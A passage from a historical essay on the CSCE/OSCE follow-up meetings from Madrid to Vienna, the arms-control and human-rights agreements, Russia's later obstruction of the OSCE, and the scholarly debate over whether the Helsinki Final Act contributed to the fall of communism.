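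In the compromise that followed, Western delegations got several weeks of review but gave up the guarantee that the Madrid meeting would set a date for its successor. This gave the Soviet side leverage. For most of the next three years, it refused to commit to another review meeting unless Madrid produced a conference on military security.

Both alliances wanted a conference on military security, but they disagreed about what it should do. Poland, on behalf of the Warsaw Pact, proposed a conference on "military détente and disarmament" in Warsaw. France, with support from nearly all of NATO, proposed one that would begin with stricter confidence-building measures covering Europe from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Reagan administration endorsed the French plan three weeks after taking office. The United States and its allies insisted that any agreement on military security include substantial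 commitments on human rights.

The delegates had settled much of the text by July 1981, but they could not agree on the area the measures would cover, because Moscow wanted to include North America. On 13 December, the Polish government imposed martial law and suppressed the independent trade union Solidarity. NATO countries announced that they would not negotiate until Poland lifted martial law, released the people it had interned, and resumed talks with Solidarity and the Church. Their delegates sat in silence during the drafting sessions. The conference adjourned for eight months in March 1982.

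Poland had not met the conditions when the meeting resumed in November, but the Western delegations negotiated anyway, asking instead for amendments to the draft. This retreat shows a weakness in using the meetings as leverage. A government that refuses to negotiate gives up its own chance of getting anything, and several Western governments also wanted the military conference. West Germany and the Soviet Union were particularly keen to settle it before NATO began installing new American missiles in Europe in the autumn of 1983, though for opposite reasons.

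Neutral and non-aligned states had drafted the compromise text, and in June 1983 the Spanish prime minister, Felipe González, proposed a way to divide the last disputed points. The most important was a meeting of experts on human contacts (family visits, emigration and marriage across borders), which Moscow had firmly opposed. On 1 July Anatoly Kovalev, the former chief Soviet negotiator in Geneva, announced that his delegation would work within the Spanish proposal. Malta then held out for a special meeting on Mediterranean security, as it had at the start of the CSCE, and gave way when the other states decided to hold the closing session with or without it.

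The East got its military conference, which opened in Stockholm in January 1984, and the West got experts' meetings on human rights in Ottawa and on human contacts in Bern. Western governments also largely determined the scope of the Stockholm conference's first stage, limiting it to confidence-building measures so that it could not become a general debate on disarmament.

The closing document added some detail to the Final Act's promises. States were to decide applications for family reunification and marriage within six months, keep emigration fees moderate in relation to the average monthly wage, and ensure workers' right to form and join trade unions. The delegates failed to agree to ban the jamming of foreign radio or the expulsion of journalists for what they had written.

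These concessions helped few people at first. Jewish emigration from the Soviet Union fell from 1,314 in 1983 to 896 in 1984. Fry judges that Soviet conduct under the Final Act had fallen to its lowest point since 1975. In Madrid, Moscow had agreed to new human-rights commitments and further meetings in exchange for a military conference, but it treated the new commitments much as it had treated the earlier ones.

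### Stockholm, 1984–86

The Stockholm conference dealt only with military security, so the two sides bargained over what a security agreement should contain. The Soviet Union mostly proposed general pledges, including a treaty on not using force, a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, and zones free of nuclear weapons. NATO wanted measures that outsiders could check, and proposed exchanges of information about forces, a yearly calendar of exercises, 45 days' notice, compulsory invitations to observers, and inspection. Eastern delegates called this spying. The conference spent most of 1984 arguing about procedure.

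In June 1984 Ronald Reagan told the Irish parliament that the United States would discuss a pledge on the non-use of force if this brought the Soviet Union to negotiate concrete measures. The Soviet side did not respond at first. After Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, its delegates began to propose specific figures, such as 30 days' notice of ground exercises involving more than 20,000 troops. In October Gorbachev accepted the exchange of annual plans. Thomas Delworth, the Canadian who had defended the Final Act against its critics in 1975, presented NATO's compromise in June 1986, and in late August the Soviet delegation agreed to inspection from the air. The negotiators stopped the clock again on 19 September, the last official day, and settled the remaining numbers over the weekend.

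| | Final Act, 1975 | Stockholm document, 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice | 21 days | 42 days |
| Exercises that states must announce | more than 25,000 troops | at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks; 3,000 troops in amphibious landings or parachute drops |
| Soviet territory covered | within 250 km of the frontier | everything west of the Urals |
| Observers | at the host's discretion | compulsory invitation above 17,000 troops, or 5,000 in landings and parachute assaults |
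| Yearly calendar of exercises | none | by 15 November for the following year |
| Inspection | none | on request, with no right of refusal |

The calendar also barred states from holding exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had announced them a year ahead, or two years ahead for more than 75,000 troops. This made it harder to use sudden manoeuvres as a threat, as the Soviet army had done in 1981 with an exercise of about 100,000 troops intended to intimidate Poland.

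A state that requested an inspection because it suspected a breach had to give its reason, but a dispute about the reason could not delay the visit. The other government had to answer within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36. No state had to accept more than three inspections a year, or more than one from the same country. According to Fry, the Soviet Union had never before accepted verification of military activity on its own territory in an East–West agreement.

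The Soviet Union kept the agreement. In late August 1987, American inspectors spent 48 hours at an exercise near Minsk and found that it matched the Soviet announcement. In October, Soviet inspectors visited NATO exercises in Turkey and West Germany.

Moscow also got its pledge on the non-use of force, though in a form it can't have wanted in 1984. The pledge applies to states within the same alliance, which contradicted the Soviet justification for invading Czechoslovakia, and it also refers to human rights.

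The meetings that the West had obtained in Madrid went much worse. In Ottawa in 1985, human-rights experts met for six weeks with 45 proposals before them, but the Soviet delegation rejected every draft of a closing document. A cultural forum in Budapest that autumn also ended without an agreed text. In Bern in the spring of 1986, 34 states would have accepted a modest document on human contacts, but the United States refused. Michael Novak, the American ambassador, told the US Helsinki Commission that the compromise was a "pale imitation" of the Western proposal and in places weaker than the Final Act. West European governments were disappointed, and Soviet officials could this time blame Washington for blocking a humanitarian agreement.

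Novak had a reasonable case, since a weak new text can undermine a stronger old one. The Bern meeting still produced some results. The Soviet Union used the occasion to resolve about 200 people's cases, and Romania had approved nearly 1,200 people for emigration to the United States by 1 June. Eastern governments evidently found it easier to let particular people leave than to sign a rule obliging them to let others leave later.

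By September 1986 the states had concluded a major military agreement but nothing comparable on human rights. According to the Helsinki Commission, Western delegations based their demands on this imbalance at the next review meeting, which opened in Vienna six weeks later.

### Vienna, 1986–89

The Warsaw Pact governments wanted to move from announcing military exercises to cutting armies. Poland proposed that the conference begun in Stockholm go on to negotiate cuts in conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals, and the Soviet ambassador, Yuri Kashlev, suggested a first cut of 100,000 to 150,000 troops on each side. Eduard Shevardnadze, the Soviet foreign minister, also surprised the opening session by inviting all the states to a conference in Moscow on humanitarian questions.

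Western delegates were suspicious of the Moscow invitation because it would let a government that still held political prisoners present itself as a host on human rights. They did not reject it, but Warren Zimmermann, the head of the American delegation, said the decision would depend on the host's record, and that journalists and private organisations would need the same free access they had had in Madrid. Moscow wanted to host for the sake of its reputation, which gave Western governments another way to bargain for concessions.

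The Western states made sixteen proposals on human rights. They wanted governments to abolish exit visas, end the jamming of broadcasts, stop punishing people who monitored the Final Act, and prohibit torture and the abuse of psychiatry. They also proposed a separate conference on the "human dimension", their term for all the CSCE's human-rights and humanitarian commitments. This time they asked for results as well as written promises. Shcharansky, whom the Soviet authorities had released earlier that year, had advised the US Helsinki Commission to allow no progress in any field until there was progress in the humanitarian basket. Fry says this essentially became the American position.

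Anatoly Marchenko, a founding member of the Moscow Helsinki Group, died in Chistopol prison on 8 December 1986. Neutral delegations that had never criticised the Soviet Union by name now did so. When Zimmermann and other NATO delegates observed a silence in Marchenko's honour, the Soviet and Bulgarian delegations walked out. On 17 December Gorbachev telephoned Sakharov in Gorky to say that he and Elena Bonner could return to Moscow. Fry suggests that Gorbachev wanted to reduce the criticism of Marchenko's death. Gorbachev may well have had other reasons, since he was also trying to win over educated people at home.

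Over the next year the Soviet Union released about 300 political prisoners, and Jewish emigration rose from 914 in 1986 to 8,155 in 1987. Then progress slowed. In March 1988 Zimmermann told the conference that Soviet prisons still held about as many political prisoners as the government had freed, including 13 Helsinki monitors, and that emigration had stopped rising. Soviet negotiators had attached more than 200 amendments to an Austrian and Swiss draft on humanitarian questions. Zimmermann said they were as reluctant to move on human rights as they had been in Brezhnev's time.

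NATO was also partly responsible for the delay. It did not present its own military proposal until July 1987, because France wanted the talks on force cuts to take place within the CSCE and the United States wanted them to be independent. The allies agreed to place the talks in the context of the CSCE but restrict them to the 23 members of the two alliances. Sweden objected that neutral countries would have to rely on second-hand information about negotiations that affected their security.

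In May 1988 the neutral and non-aligned states submitted a complete draft that largely favoured the West. Reagan and Gorbachev met in Moscow soon afterwards, and on 5 August Kashlev accepted the draft. Romania then became the main opponent. It declared that it would not be bound by provisions on human rights and religion that it had tried to change, but it did not block consensus. The Canadian ambassador replied that under the rules every provision bound every state equally.

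The Vienna meeting ended in January 1989 with agreements on both security and human rights. All 35 states would negotiate further confidence-building measures, and the 23 members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact would begin talks on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE). On human rights, the states promised to respect the rights of Helsinki monitors, allow normal reception of foreign radio, and decide family reunification and urgent travel cases within set time limits. They also agreed to hold three conferences on the human dimension, in Paris in 1989, Copenhagen in 1990 and Moscow in 1991. Because the Moscow conference came last, Western governments had more than two years to see how the Soviet Union behaved before it hosted.

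The concluding document also set up a procedure, later known as the Vienna mechanism, by which one state could question another about human rights at any time. It has four steps:

1. A state may ask another for information about a case or a situation, and the other state must respond.
2. It may ask for a bilateral meeting on the question, which the other state must hold.
3. It may bring the case to the attention of all the other participating states through diplomatic channels.
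4. It may raise the case at the human-dimension conferences and at the follow-up meetings.

The procedure includes no penalty. But before 1989, a foreign ministry could refuse to accept a letter about a prisoner on the ground that his case was an internal matter. A government that has agreed to answer such letters can't easily claim that they violate the principle of non-intervention.

These concessions seem to have depended on Gorbachev as well as on the linkage. The West had also demanded progress on human rights in return for security talks under Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko, and had received very little except words. Bond considers the first decade of review meetings unproductive and dates the change to Gorbachev's rise, and the comparison with Madrid supports him. Because Western delegations had kept the forum going, they could insist on military agreements and human-rights commitments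 in the same document once a Soviet leader badly wanted the first and was willing to loosen controls at home.

### Force cuts and the Moscow document

Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia and East Germany broke their new promises by beginning fresh crackdowns as the Vienna meeting ended. At the Paris conference that summer, Western delegates criticised Bulgaria for expelling ethnic Turks and East Germany for shooting people who tried to cross the Berlin Wall, but the criticism had little immediate effect.

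The military talks went faster than expected. When Gorbachev called for a summit of the CSCE states in late 1989, the United States agreed to attend only if the CFE treaty was ready to sign. Western governments had used Brezhnev's wish for a summit in much the same way fifteen years earlier, but to obtain humanitarian texts. Twenty-two states signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990, one fewer than had begun the talks, because Germany had reunified. It limited each side to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, with inspections to verify the cuts.

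The leaders in Paris also endorsed the Vienna Document of 1990, which built on the Stockholm rules and was separate from the concluding document of the Vienna meeting. States were now to exchange information every year on their forces, military budgets and plans for deploying major weapons. They could ask one another to explain unusual military activity, and would meet annually to assess how well the measures were working.

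The human-dimension conference that Shevardnadze had proposed opened in Moscow in September 1991, a few weeks after a coup against Gorbachev failed. The states went further there than in any earlier text, declaring "categorically and irrevocably" that their human-dimension commitments were "matters of direct and legitimate concern" to all of them and did not belong exclusively to the internal affairs of the state concerned. In Belgrade and Madrid, Soviet diplomats had called criticism of their country's human-rights record interference in internal affairs.

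The Moscow document also strengthened the procedure from Vienna. If a state believed that another posed a particularly serious threat to human-rights commitments, and nine others supported it, it could have an expert rapporteur investigate without the accused government's consent. This is one of the few exceptions to the consensus rule. The Soviet Union ceased to exist within three months, and Russia and the other successor states took on its commitments.

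### Russia's objections and the use of consensus

During the Cold War, Moscow wanted security agreements that required Western consent. It is hard to name anything comparable that Russia wanted from the OSCE by the 2000s and could get only by accepting scrutiny. Western governments still expected Russia to accept election observers, field missions and criticism of its human-rights record, but they had much less to offer in return.

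Bond reports that Vladimir Putin thought the OSCE concentrated on human rights at the expense of security and economic questions. Putin also objected that its missions worked almost entirely in formerly communist states, so that Western countries inspected Eastern ones. In 2007 he called it a "vulgar instrument" of other countries' foreign policy.

Putin's complaint was partly about balance, which had been the Western argument in Vienna, and Bond concedes that the complaint had some basis. Britain and Ireland kept the OSCE out of Northern Ireland. The European Union shielded its members and candidates from most of the scrutiny it supported elsewhere, and it backed closing the missions in Estonia and Latvia in 2001. But a desire for fairer scrutiny can't explain everything Russia did, because Russia could have asked for more missions in the West and instead mostly worked to have fewer in the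 East.

Because the OSCE decides by consensus, Russia could obstruct its work. Russia blocked the final declaration of the ministerial meeting in November 2000, the first after Putin became president. It shut down the OSCE's group in Chechnya and, after invading Georgia in 2008, forced the mission there to close. It also refused to let the OSCE observe Russian elections and threatened to veto budget increases. The Helsinki Commission finds that Russia has made it normal to deny consensus on key issues, especially in the human dimension. The Commission also describes linkage working in reverse, with legal protection for OSCE staff stalled by an attempt to tie it to a renegotiation of every OSCE commitment.

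The consensus rule helped the West in the 1980s because Moscow wanted new agreements, but it is much less useful against a state that is content with no new agreements.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 broke the principles on force, frontiers and territorial integrity that Brezhnev had worked hard to obtain. The OSCE had to evacuate its monitoring mission, and the authorities in occupied areas later imprisoned some of the mission's local staff. Russia has refused to deal with rapporteurs investigating abuses there or to allow inspections of its military activity. In 2023 it also stopped taking part in the yearly exchange of military data under the Vienna Document. The measures of 1986 and 1990 had outlasted the Soviet Union by three decades, but they included no way to force a state to keep applying them.

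### The OSCE in 2025 and 2026

The organisation still exists, with 57 participating states, but it struggles to make even routine decisions. At their December 2024 meeting in Malta, ministers agreed only on four senior appointments and on the date and place of their next meeting.

In February 2026 Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, told the Swiss chairman that the OSCE had come close to a "real threat of self-destruction", according to Sputnik's *Lavrov Says OSCE Facing Real Threat of Self-Destruction* (2026). Kommersant's *Лавров высказался о возможности выхода России из ОБСЕ* reports that in June he called it "half-dead" and said he would certainly leave, except that the other members would stay. He added that the decision was Putin's. Dmitry Polyansky, Russia's ambassador to the OSCE, opposed leaving and said it would be a gift to the West, according to the headline of Sputnik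 Serbia's *Излазак Русије из ОЕБС-а био би поклон за Запад* (2026).

In a May interview summarised in Rambler's *«На рельсах большой войны»*, Polyansky had said that few other channels to Western governments remained, and that the OSCE at least allowed an "exchange of monologues" which diplomats reported to their capitals. This suggests that Lavrov's remark was more a complaint than a plan. If Russia left, it would lose its veto and its audience there.

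The other states cannot easily remove Russia either. Kommersant says the rules contain no procedure for expulsion. In 1992 the states excluded Yugoslavia by "consensus minus one", a formula that disregards the objection of the state concerned. Kommersant does not expect it to work against Russia, because the members disagree about whether to use it.

Neither Lavrov nor the American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, attended the foreign ministers' meeting in Lugano on 3 and 4 December 2026. The organisation still had no agreed chair for 2027. According to TASS's *OSCE Ministerial meeting to be held in Switzerland’s Lugano* (2026), Cyprus and Georgia both wanted the post, Turkey was blocking Cyprus, and Austria had offered to step in. LB.ua's *Сьогодні у Швейцарії пройде зустріч ОБСЄ* (2026) reports that Azerbaijan was also interested, but that its human-rights record made it unacceptable. Switzerland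 had at least secured a budget for 2026 and 2027.

La Nouvelle Tribune's *OSCE : la Russie et la Biélorussie dénoncent la militarisation de l'Europe* (2026) describes a joint statement that Russia and Belarus issued on the second day. The two countries called on NATO and EU members to address the "root causes" of the security crisis and to show restraint in their military exercises. They also said that conditions were not right for discussing an update of conventional arms control. In Vienna in 1986, talks on conventional forces were one of the main things the Warsaw Pact wanted, so the West could ask for human-rights commitments in return.

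## Whether the human-rights commitments changed anything

By the end of 1991 communist rule had collapsed in the Soviet Union and in the six allies that signed the Final Act with it. The collapse came after the human-rights promises, but that doesn't show that the promises contributed to it. When historians say that the Final Act mattered, they may mean that it changed what dissidents did, changed how communist governments treated people, or helped bring those governments down. A historian can believe any one of these claims and doubt the other two without contradiction.

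For years, few scholars gave the Helsinki conference much credit. *Die KSZE im Ost-West-Konflikt* (Peter and Wentker, 2012) describes how détente seemed to have ended with the invasion of Afghanistan and martial law in Poland, and the Final Act's reputation suffered as a result. The British historian Timothy Garton Ash called the Final Act's power to transform Eastern Europe a "Helsinki myth" constructed after the event. He attributed the upheavals of 1989 to economic and social conditions inside the communist countries, and especially to the courage of their oppositions, with Western policy playing a secondary role at most.

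In the best-known reply, *The Helsinki Effect*, the political scientist Daniel Thomas (2001) argues that the Final Act's human-rights norms contributed directly to the demise of communism. He and Garton Ash disagree less about the dissidents than their slogans suggest, since Garton Ash gives the opposition the leading role and Thomas asks what helped it to organise.

### What dissidents did with the text

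Thomas's strongest argument is that the Final Act gave opposition forces a common platform, which Jews who wanted to emigrate, Baptists and Crimean Tatars had lacked before 1975.

Thomas interviewed dozens of officials and activists, and people who spent years campaigning under the Helsinki name have some reason to remember the Final Act as important. But the KGB's papers support the same conclusion. According to the National Security Archive, protests picked up again soon after the KGB's reassuring report of October 1975, and by the end of the year dissidents were using the Final Act as their main way to invite foreign pressure.

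In *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* (2011), Sarah Snyder describes an international network of monitors, émigrés, private committees, diplomats and members of the American Congress who shared information and pressed governments to use it. In her account, this network and the Helsinki follow-up meetings sustained each other. The Universal Declaration had set out much the same rights since 1948, but it did not establish a series of conferences where thirty-four foreign delegations could raise a prisoner's case by name.

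The best evidence that the text reached people outside this network comes from East Germany. In January 1976 the Ministry for State Security (MfS), the secret police or Stasi, warned the party leadership about "massive" Western interference on behalf of citizens who wanted to leave. According to the archive's introduction to this warning, the MfS's *Information über westliche Menschenrechtsgruppen und ihre Kontakte zu DDR-Bürgern* (1976), a growing number of East Germans cited the Final Act in applications for exit permits from that year on. Some protested in public. Their placards mostly appealed to the United Nations conventions and the Helsinki decisions, according to the MfS's *Analyse Entwicklung Wirksamkeit politisch operative Arbeit*, an internal review of 1976–77. The Stasi is a good source here because it had no motive to make the Final Act look good.

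This does not mean that the Final Act created dissent. The National Security Archive dates the first wave of Soviet dissent to about 1965 and its peak to 1968. Charter 77 could also rely on the UN Covenants, and Poland's Workers' Defence Committee was formed to help workers whom the state had punished after the June 1976 strikes over food prices. In his Atlantic Council essay, Fried calls the number of dissidents in the region "tiny", though he thinks their influence was far greater than their number. But there is little serious dispute that the Final Act changed the dissidents' methods and gave them a better audience.

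### Exit permits as a test of government behaviour

Evidence that people quoted the Final Act to governments doesn't show that it changed how those governments behaved. East Germany provides one of the better examples of a change in official rules. The Madrid review meeting ended in September 1983 with new promises on family reunification and marriage, and within days, on 15 September, East Germany issued a regulation on the subject. This suggests that its government was not ignoring the CSCE altogether.

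But the regulation did very little for most applicants. According to Hans-Hermann Hertle's *Der KSZE-Folgeprozess in Wien*, officials applied it to fewer than 5 per cent of the people asking to leave, and only those people could appeal against a refusal. Everyone else had no rights, and offices did not have to answer or even accept their letters. In late 1988, while the Vienna meeting was still in session, East Germany issued broader travel rules to escape criticism.

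Emigration figures are a stricter test of the commitments' effect than regulations are. Communist governments decided who could leave, so the figures roughly measure what those governments would permit, and the countries that received the emigrants could check them. The Soviet column below adds up the yearly figures in *A Half Century of Jewish Emigration from the Former Soviet Union* (Tolts, 2021), which include non-Jewish relatives. The German column counts people who moved from East to West Germany, with or without permission, and comes from *Deutsch-deutsche Übersiedlungsstatistik 1961-1990* (German History in Documents and Images).

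| Year | Jews and relatives leaving the Soviet Union (thousands) | People moving from East to West Germany (thousands) |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| 1972 | 31.7 | 17.2 |
| 1973 | 34.8 | 15.2 |
| 1974 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
| 1975 | 13.2 | 16.3 |
| 1976 | 14.3 | 15.2 |
| 1977 | 16.8 | 12.1 |
| 1978 | 28.9 | 12.1 |
| 1979 | 51.4 | 12.5 |
| 1980 | 21.5 | 12.8 |
| 1981 | 9.5 | 15.4 |
| 1982 | 2.7 | 13.2 |
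| 1983 | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| 1984 | 0.9 | 41.0 |
| 1985 | 1.2 | 24.9 |
| 1986 | 0.9 | 26.2 |
| 1987 | 8.2 | 19.0 |
| 1988 | 19.0 | 39.8 |
| 1989 | 69.5 | 343.9 |

#### Soviet Jews

Soviet Jewish emigration averaged about 29,000 people a year in the three full years before the Final Act was signed, and about 20,000 a year in the three full years after. It almost quadrupled between 1975 and 1979, but 1975 is a misleading baseline. Emigration had already reached 34,800 in 1973, when diplomats were still arguing about the agenda, and then fell by more than half in two years.

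Moscow's relations with Washington explain the swings in Jewish emigration better. Emigration first rose during Nixon's détente, fell as Moscow and Congress quarrelled over the Jackson–Vanik amendment, and peaked in 1979, when Carter and Brezhnev signed the SALT II strategic arms treaty. JTA's late-1987 report *Ups and Downs of Jewish Emigration Linked to U.S.-Soviet Relations* makes this case and notes that many people blamed the 1980 slump on Carter's reaction to the invasion of Afghanistan.

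The timing of that slump doesn't quite fit this explanation. JTA's *Report on Soviet Jewish Emigration* says the research bureau of the National Conference on Soviet Jewry believed that top Soviet officials had decided to cut emigration in the summer of 1979, months before the invasion of Afghanistan. The bureau had no Soviet document to prove this, but inferred it from the monthly emigration figures, which had been about 4,000 and then began to drop. If the inference is right, the invasion worsened a decline that had already begun.

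The Final Act remained in force, but just over 4,000 Jews left the Soviet Union from 1983 to 1986, about as many as in one good month of 1979, despite the Madrid promises. In November 1986, as the Vienna meeting opened, Moscow issued a decree on emigration that it presented as liberal. The National Conference on Soviet Jewry, in a report summarised in JTA's *Soviet Jewish Emigration Remains at a Stagnant Low*, found that the decree tightened the restrictions.

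Emigration recovered under Gorbachev. Officials of an intergovernmental migration committee attributed the 1987 rise to his policies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *8,011 Soviet Jews Left in 1987, Most Since 1981, Panel Reports*. Western governments were also demanding exit permits in Vienna at that time, so the case that the review meetings helped is strongest for this period. By 1990 the state had stopped holding people back, and the figures from then on mainly reflect how many wanted to leave, a number that had grown. About 200,000 people left that year. Sidney Heitman's *Soviet Jewish Emigration at a Crossroads* explains that many were fleeing economic disorder and a new popular antisemitism that they feared would make them scapegoats.

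Until 1989 all the emigrants in Tolts's figures left on Israeli visas, though by the late 1970s most went elsewhere, mainly to the United States. The number that Western delegations quoted most often as a measure of Soviet compliance therefore counted people who left through a channel that had opened several years before Helsinki and who were officially bound for Israel, which had not signed the Final Act.

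#### East Germans

The Final Act's effect should be easier to show in East Germany, because people applying to leave cited it. The Munich Institut für Zeitgeschichte's *The GDR in the Helsinki Process, 1972-1985*, which presents a study by the historian Anja Hanisch, describes a sudden rise in applications. Yet in every year from 1976 to 1983, fewer people reached West Germany from the East than in 1975.

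The totals may hide some improvement. Officials treated some family and marriage cases more favourably than before, and they began to receive applications from people of working age as well as from pensioners, whom the state was happy to let leave. But officials mainly tried to discourage the new applicants. The MfS's later *Analyse Entwicklung Wirksamkeit politisch operative Arbeit*, covering 1978, records 612 people under criminal investigation in 1977 for offences connected with attempts to emigrate, and 360 in 1978. More than a third of those investigated in 1977 were accused of contact with "hostile" organisations abroad, which could mean sending details of their own case to a Western human-rights group.

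In 1984, the East German government let about 41,000 people leave. Soviet Jewish emigration fell to its lowest point that year, so the same promises cannot account for both numbers. The East German government badly needed money, and West Germany had guaranteed it a loan of a billion marks in 1983 and another of nearly that size in 1984. East German leaders also seem to have hoped to get rid of the discontented all at once, but people who saw their neighbours leave applied too. The 1984 total was not a record, since about as many people had moved west in 1963 and again in 1964.

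The applicants had reasons to leave besides their rights. The Stasi Mediathek, an online selection from the secret police's files, includes a report of complaints that wages bought hardly anything and that even well-paid people struggled to afford a car, a television or furniture. Someone who wanted to leave for economic reasons could still cite Principle VII on the form, and had good reason to. A count of applications that mentioned Helsinki would therefore measure how useful people found the text, but not how many it had persuaded to apply.

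Western governments credited their own diplomacy. The West German government told the Bundestag that departures of ethnic Germans from Eastern Europe had risen sharply since the treaties of the early 1970s and the Final Act, and it praised the combination of bilateral and multilateral efforts. The combination may have been responsible, but the treaties and the Final Act came so close together that nobody can separate their effects. In the same statement, the government recalled that many Germans had left Poland and the Soviet Union in the late 1950s, after purely bilateral negotiations.

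Together, the figures give little support to the idea that signing the Final Act by itself made governments let more people out. They fit better with the view that governments let people out when they wanted something from the West. The CSCE still had a smaller effect, because it gave Western states a regular occasion to make requests and a list of what to request. That effect depended on the West having something to offer in return.

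### How much it contributed to the end of communist rule

Thomas holds that the Final Act transformed the agenda of East–West relations and gave the opposition its platform. Groups like Charter 77 never came close to overthrowing a government in the 1970s. But when the communist parties lost their nerve in 1989, the public already knew people such as Havel, and the government could negotiate with them. They had spent twelve years demanding rights that the state had already conceded on paper. This plausibly explains why the change in Prague was peaceful and quick, but it explains less well why the change happened in 1989.

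According to Snyder, Gorbachev acted when he did because he needed better relations with the West for his economic reforms, and the Helsinki network had by then made human rights one of the conditions. The releases and concessions at Vienna fit this explanation well. In *The Final Act* (2018), Michael Cotey Morgan makes a broader argument about ideas. He holds that governments in both blocs faced a crisis of legitimacy in the 1960s and went to the conference to restore it. The text they agreed on based legitimacy largely on Western principles, including openness and rights. Brezhnev thought he could sign it without acting on it, but Gorbachev came to believe in much of it, which made it hard for him to send tanks to defend the old order.

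The historian Gottfried Niedhart has challenged Morgan on these points. He doubts that the West had any such crisis of legitimacy, and he regards the Final Act as one episode in a long and messy détente. He also finds insufficient proof that it was a crucial factor in undermining the communist governments, or that it influenced Gorbachev when he agreed in 1990 to a united Germany inside NATO. Better evidence might still turn up, but it would have to show that the commitments of 1975 led Gorbachev or his advisers to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Quotations from speeches about a "common European home" don't show this, since politicians often cite principles for decisions they have made on other grounds.

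Bond dates the change in communist conduct to Gorbachev's rise but still gives the Final Act a key role in ending the Cold War. Both claims can be true if the Final Act shaped Gorbachev's reforms, but not if he would have made much the same reforms without it.

There are good rival explanations:

- The communist economies were failing. Fried argues that Brezhnev's government looked to Western credit and technology as a substitute for reforms that might have loosened its political control, and that it never got enough of either. The fall in oil prices in 1986 then cut Soviet export earnings.
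- In Poland, the Catholic Church had kept an independent organisation throughout communist rule. Pope John Paul II drew enormous crowds when he came home in June 1979, and a year later Solidarity began to recruit what became nearly ten million members. The Moscow Helsinki Group never had more than a couple of dozen. Fried thinks that the Polish system never really recovered from Solidarity.
- Gorbachev chose not to use force in Eastern Europe in 1989. His predecessors had done so in 1956 and 1968, and the second of those invasions would have been just as illegal under the Final Act.

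The objection that there were few dissidents is weaker for East Germany. Well over 100,000 East Germans applied to leave in the 1980s, far more than belonged to any opposition group. Many used the language of the Final Act, and their departure in 1989 did as much as the demonstrations to bring down the state. But they wanted to leave the country and had no programme for reforming it.

Richard Davy's *Introduction* to a later book on the Helsinki process credits the Final Act with stimulating dissent and contributing to the peaceful end of the Cold War. In an earlier article, he objected to American historians' claims that the Final Act had endorsed the division of Europe and that its good results were an accident. He showed that the nine members of the European Community, with help from neutral states, had resisted pressure from Moscow and Washington to confirm the status quo, and had meant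 the text to be an agenda for change.

The National Security Archive uses the phrase "unintended consequences", and Davy is right that it describes only the Soviet side. But some Western negotiators expected very little. In *The Helsinki Process and Human Rights in the Soviet Union*, Iain Elliot (1989) judges that most Western representatives could not have believed when they signed that the East would observe the humanitarian basket, and that the next ten years proved them right. He still thought the public debate about the basket favoured democracies over authoritarian governments. The Nine deliberately allowed for the possibility of change, but they did not foresee Orlov's group, and much of what followed depended on people like him.

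The conference may also have mattered in ways that had little to do with human rights. Peter and Wentker report research showing that it gave the smaller Warsaw Pact states, including Poland and Hungary, more room to run their own foreign policies. It also helped the European Community's members learn to act together.

### Delay, and the problem of a single case

In every country, the first lasting political change came long after the signing. Which event counts as that change is debatable, but choosing another would seldom shift the date by more than a year or so.

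| Country | Event | Time since 1 August 1975 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Gorbachev recalls Sakharov from exile, December 1986 | 11 years 4 months |
| Hungary | Parliament legalises independent associations, January 1989 | 13 years 5 months |
| Poland | Round-table agreement with Solidarity, April 1989 | 13 years 8 months |
| East Germany | Berlin Wall opens, 9 November 1989 | 14 years 3 months |
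| Bulgaria | Party removes Todor Zhivkov, 10 November 1989 | 14 years 3 months |
| Czechoslovakia | Parliament ends the party's guaranteed leading role, 29 November 1989 | 14 years 3 months |
| Romania | Nicolae Ceaușescu flees, 22 December 1989 | 14 years 4 months |

Poland could claim a much shorter delay, of five years, because its government recognised Solidarity in 1980. It withdrew the recognition after martial law.

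Thomas's mechanism works slowly, so a long delay doesn't refute it. It has more trouble explaining why the regimes fell so close together. Czechoslovakia had Charter 77, while Bulgaria and Romania had hardly any organised Helsinki monitoring, but the leaders of all three fell within six weeks of one another. If the promises worked mainly through citizens who invoked them, change should have come sooner where more citizens did. The dates point to a common cause, most obviously the news that the Soviet army would not intervene. Local oppositions may have had more influence on what came next. Romania, where the opposition was weakest, had the bloodiest revolution of the seven.

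Albania was the only communist state in Europe that refused to sign the Final Act in 1975, yet communist rule collapsed there too. Its rulers allowed other parties in December 1990, a year after Romania's revolution, and lost power in the election of March 1992. Believers in the Helsinki effect can answer that Albania was the last to fall, and that it was following neighbours whose citizens had used the Final Act. China and Vietnam never made such promises either, and their communist parties outlasted the Soviet one. But both countries also had growing economies and no Soviet garrisons to lose, which could also explain why their parties survived.

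Comparing the seven governments can't isolate the effect of the Final Act, because they all signed the same text on the same day and, over the next fourteen years, shared an economic model, a dominant ally and eventually Gorbachev. That would require a similar bloc that went through all of this without signing, and there wasn't one. Historians can still trace steps, for example from a monitor's report to a question at the Madrid meeting to a prisoner's release. This establishes how some events happened, but not whether communist rule would have lasted longer without the Final Act.

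### What studies of many countries find

Political scientists have tried to get around the problem by comparing many states over many years. They have mostly studied United Nations human-rights treaties, which states ratify at different times, so there are always some non-members for comparison. These studies do not cover the Final Act, but the treaties are also weakly enforced.

In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui compared states' repression worldwide from 1976 to 1999, scored on a five-point scale, with the number of human-rights treaties each state had ratified. They controlled for factors such as wealth, population, democracy and war. Ratifying more treaties was not associated with better treatment of citizens, and was sometimes associated with worse treatment. However, states with more links to international non-governmental organisations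 treated people better. They called this combination of findings the "paradox of empty promises". In their view, governments often ratify treaties for show, and activists then use the accepted norms against them.

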